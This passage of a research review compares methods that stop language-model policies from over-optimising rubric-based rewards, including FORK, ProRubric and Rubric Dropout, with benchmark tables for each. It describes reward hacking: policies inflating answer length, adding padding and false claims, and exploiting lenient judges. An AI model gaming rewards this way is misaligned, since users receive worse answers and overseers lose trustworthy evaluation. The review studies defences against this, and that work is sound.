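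The researchers first tested how often the repaired rubrics gave the better response a higher score, using pairs where the better one was already known. Repairing the rubrics raised average accuracy over nine test sets from 70.1% to 77.1%. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing a flawed response, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. The gain was largest with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model used in the main tests. GLM-5.1's original rubrics were much better on one of the benchmarks, and repairing them raised accuracy on that benchmark by less than a point.

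The effect on training was smaller. The researchers trained three small policies using rubrics for 2,000 user queries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model that Liu and colleagues' Llama policy fooled. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 28.9% to 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and to 33.6% with repaired ones. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the repair delayed the point at which quality starts to fall.

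### Telling excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (2026) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors near the top of the reward range. The reason is easiest to see when training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The policy with the best balance of reward and drift then gives a response $y$ the probability

$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is its probability under the starting policy and $r$ its reward. Because the reward is in an exponent, training multiplies the highest-scoring responses far more than the rest.

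Suppose 45% of a policy's responses are poor (quality 0.1), 45% are ordinary (0.4), 9% are good (0.7) and 1% are excellent (1.0). The table gives the average quality after training with $\beta=0.1$ under each of three judges.

| Judge | Responses it misjudges | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0.87 |
| Scores poor answers as ordinary | 45% | 0.82 |
| Scores good answers as excellent | 9% | 0.73 |

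The third judge is wrong one-fifth as often as the second but does nearly three times as much damage. It scores good answers as highly as excellent ones, and good answers are nine times as common. The second judge's errors hardly matter because they involve poor and ordinary answers, which training moves away from anyway.

The proposed remedy is to compare strong, varied responses and write criteria that separate them. Ryu and colleagues say this delays over-optimisation. In the *Rubric Armor* tests, rubrics refined this way raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 27.7% to 40.0%. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%, so much of the gain came with longer answers.

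RubricHub already includes a step like this, yet the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on it still diverged. Finer distinctions among the best answers probably help only if the new criteria describe what makes an answer excellent. If they mostly reward more content, they repeat the rubric's imbalance.

### Counting unnecessary and false sentences

An ordinary rubric score resembles recall in information retrieval, which is the share of relevant material that a search finds. It leaves out precision, the share of what the search finds that is relevant. FORK, a method from Ryu and colleagues, adds precision to the reward.

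A judge model splits the response into sentences, and precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The judge matches sentences to criteria, and each criterion is worth one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it. If three sentences all recommend paracetamol, each gets a third of the credit for that criterion. The judge then sets a threshold for the response, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three sentences would count as necessary unless it also matched another criterion, even though the reader needs one of them.

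The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the importance of recall and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, the two count equally.

| Response | Recall | Precision | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a lot, mostly padding | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
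| Covers less, little padding | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| One correct sentence | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Both measures score the second response higher than the first. The third response shows why the harmonic mean is safer, because a simple average gives one correct sentence as high a score as a long answer that covers most of the rubric. Ryu and colleagues found that a policy trained with the simple average had a recall of 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for one trained with the harmonic mean.

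In the warfarin example, the plain rubric gave 0.60 to the short answer and 1.00 to both long ones, with or without the false claim about vitamin K. If each point takes one sentence, the short answer has perfect precision and a reward of 0.75. The long answer with the false claim has a precision of 0.8 and a reward of 0.89, and the accurate long answer gets 1.00. Training would now favour removing the false claim, which it didn't under the plain rubric. But the dangerous answer still scores higher than the short one, because a false claim that could cause a blood clot lowers precision no more than a pointless sentence does.

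FORK also penalizes true and useful warnings that the rubric omits, because they lower precision just as padding does. If the rubric leaves out a fatal drug interaction, for example, FORK discourages the policy from mentioning it.

### How well the precision term worked

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 judged the results.

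| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against starting model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Plain rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Preference over the starting model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three-quarters of the plain rubric's gain in recall and clearly beat the starting model, to which the plain rubric had lost heavily. On HealthBench prompts, FORK raised the win rate from 7.1% to 74.1% with almost the same recall. In science, FORK won 61.5% of comparisons and the plain rubric won 38.6%.

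The plain-rubric policy was an unusually weak opponent. In one answer about coughs and allergies, it repeatedly signed off and then restarted the same advice until the answer was cut short. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy, trained with a different judge, still won about a fifth of its comparisons. FORK's 68.0% is more useful than the size of the improvement because it comes from a direct comparison with the starting model.

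A much simpler reward did nearly as well (third row of the table). For this reward, the judge compared each response with one from the starting model, considering the rubric, necessity and correctness together, and gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. FORK did better mainly by covering more of the rubric.

GPT-5.4 also rated the answers on Mahmoud and colleagues' five qualities. FORK's policy scored 4.81 out of 7 for factual correctness, against 3.77 for the plain-rubric policy and 4.90 for the starting model. The precision term therefore prevented most of the loss in factual correctness but didn't produce a gain over the starting model. The policy's improvement over that model came from completeness and safety.

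The judge used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which emphasise false claims and padding, the two faults that FORK penalises. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical comparisons with Rezaei and colleagues' instructions, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%. The change had a far larger effect on a variant of FORK that measures precision with criteria written for each prompt before training. Its win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, which put it ahead of FORK with $\beta=1$.

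Ryu and colleagues left the plain-rubric policies out of the second test because they had done so badly in the first. That is unfortunate because one policy's result changed by 68 points between the tests, so others might also have changed a lot. FORK did well under both sets of instructions, but the evidence that the plain rubric makes answers worse than before training comes only from the first set.

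### Groups of criteria that must all hold

To stop easy points from offsetting a wrong decision, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group.

Suppose someone describes symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Three cover the urgent decision, including telling the person to call an ambulance, and three cover background information.

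| Response | Urgent criteria met | Background criteria met | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance, no background | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leaves out the ambulance, some background | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Leaves out the ambulance, full background | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum scores both responses that leave out the ambulance above the first response, which includes it. Grouping moves the second response below the first, but the third still ties with the first because the group scores are added together. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

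Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the reward. If a group has four criteria and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently, then meeting the fourth completes the group one time in eight. If the policy meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth completes the group 73% of the time. Training therefore favours finishing a nearly complete group over meeting isolated criteria. However, the training signal is weaker when a group is hard to complete. With all the criteria in a single group, all the responses in a sampled set received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, and those sets gave GRPO no training signal.

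In the full method, ProRubric, a model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. It can therefore penalise faults that are not in the original rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward | Physicians' agreed criteria | HealthBench rubric score |
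|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and at 8 billion parameters it scored 45.8 against 29.5. Grouping the original criteria produced most of the gain in medicine. Rewriting them mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and grouping alone recovered at most 3.2. Each figure for a trained policy is an average of three runs.

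The physicians' score remained far below the starting model's. After training with ProRubric, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. In the researchers' editing test, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the ProRubric reward by only 2.2 points, and naming an extra item raised it by the same amount, so a response could still replace that recommendation with an extra item without losing reward.

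Two judge models that were not given a rubric disagreed on whether ProRubric's policy was better than the starting model. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model over ProRubric's policy in 33% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. Both chose the starting model more often when comparing it with the weighted-sum policy (66% and 94%, respectively), so under both judges ProRubric's policy did better against the starting model than the weighted-sum policy did.

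Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the physicians' criteria more than training with any of these rewards. The researchers trained the starting model to imitate RubricHub's released responses, each of which was the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3, twelve points above the starting model. This approach uses the rubric once to select responses, instead of optimizing the model against it for hundreds of steps. However, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions fell by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

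*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for tasks with images, giving no reward to a response that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This rule would reject both responses that leave out the ambulance, but it depends on the rubric's author labelling the right criteria as essential.

### Scoring a random subset of criteria

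In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues don't change the criteria but score only some of them at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns no reward at steps where that criterion isn't scored. The name comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one part.

All responses to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria. If each response had its own subset, GRPO would treat random differences in score as differences in quality. For example, two identical answers to the bicarbonate question might calculate the dose and recommend 150 without explaining why. One would score 1.00 if its subset left out the criterion on explaining partial dosing, and the other would score 0.60 if its subset left out the criterion on the formula.

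Dropping half the criteria at random halves each response's lead over its group on average, before GRPO rescales the scores, so any benefit has to come from the variation around that average. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first lead disappears half the time and the second only one time in sixteen. Broad improvements therefore receive a steadier reward than tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

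They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts from the hard part of HealthBench and 368 from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

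The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policies. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance, such as comparisons between studies. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Most of the over-crediting remained, and the science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600.

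A repeated experiment casts doubt on the medical result. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The single run without dropout scored 23.2, so the first run showed a gain of 3.0 points and the second showed none. The 2.0-point gain at 8 billion parameters comes from one run per condition, so it could easily be chance. The science result is more secure because late scores rose by 2.1 to 7.0 points at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

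Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. RubricHub contains many near-duplicates. One prompt is a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of its 16 criteria require the peak age range. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a separate section on the upper age limit, while another requires a brief, direct statement.

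Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size. However, the largest gain uses the weaker of the two repeated medical runs. Comparing the earlier pair of runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

POW3R, which reweights the criteria at each step to favour those on which the policy's responses differ most, did worse than leaving the reward unchanged. Its late medical score was 27.0, again from a single run. Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

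### What dropout adds over stopping early

Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, which suggests that stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint is a simpler remedy. In science, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. In medicine, the corresponding scores were 31.2 and 30.1. Stopping early also saves computing time.

Dropout is still useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training, because it reduces the harm from training past the peak. Finding the peak requires a stronger judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, whereas dropout needs no additional judge calls. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the prompts, the policies with dropout kept their advantage.

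Dropout might also raise the peak score slightly. In science, the best scores with dropout were about 2 points higher at 8 billion parameters, up to 3 points higher at 1.7 billion, and nearly unchanged at 4 billion. Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements from a single run, so repeated runs are needed to confirm any gain.

### Fixed checks outside the judge

When a criterion specifies a definite value, a program can check it. In Yu and colleagues' method, a language model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. For the bicarbonate question, the program would check whether the response recommends 150 milliequivalents, but a judge would still have to decide whether the response explains why.

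On 15 mostly visual benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than one trained only on final answers. That comparison shows the value of adding criteria to answer checks. Yu and colleagues examined the effect of moving checks out of the judge in separate audits, and report that fixed checks and hidden answers reduced undeserved credit.

### Which gap each remedy addresses

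Some remedies correct the judge and others correct the rubric, so a developer has to know which is failing before choosing one.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria against tricks | Rubric gap, for faults that somebody has noticed | GPT-5.4 |
| MetaRubric | Judge error, especially credit for missing content | Known answers on PubMedQA |
| RubricArmor | Rubric gap, for flaws that an attacker finds | GPT-4.1, labelled response pairs |
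| *Chasing the Tail* | Rubric gap among the best answers | GPT-4.1, labelled response pairs |
| FORK | Rubric gap, for padding and false claims | GPT-5.4 |
| ProRubric | Easy points offsetting a wrong decision | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna |
| Rubric Dropout | Neither gap directly; slows exploitation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Fixed checks | Judge error on definite values | Mostly programs, GPT-4o-mini |

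Changes to the rubric still rely on a judge, and some require harder judgments. FORK's training judge had to decide which sentences were necessary. Its verdicts on this correlated at 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.72 for ordinary criteria. ProRubric's judge has to decide whether a whole stage of a consultation succeeded. In either case, a lenient judge could undo much of the benefit.

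Dropout has the opposite limitation because it was tested only with rubrics. The tests don't show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's. A model could keep more of its rubric score and still write answers full of padding and errors the rubric doesn't list.

None of the tests of RubricArmor, FORK, ProRubric or Rubric Dropout had human evaluators compare the trained policies' answers. ProRubric did compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' on existing HealthBench answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. But on the criteria for complex responses it scored 0.45, compared with the average physician's 0.57, and a policy that writes 9,800-character answers is likely to give the judge complex responses to grade.

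Goel and colleagues' study of research plans comes closest to testing a remedy with human evaluators, because its reward included a word limit and general guidelines. But the experts compared the trained policy's plans only with the starting model's, so their preference doesn't show whether the limit and guidelines were responsible for it.
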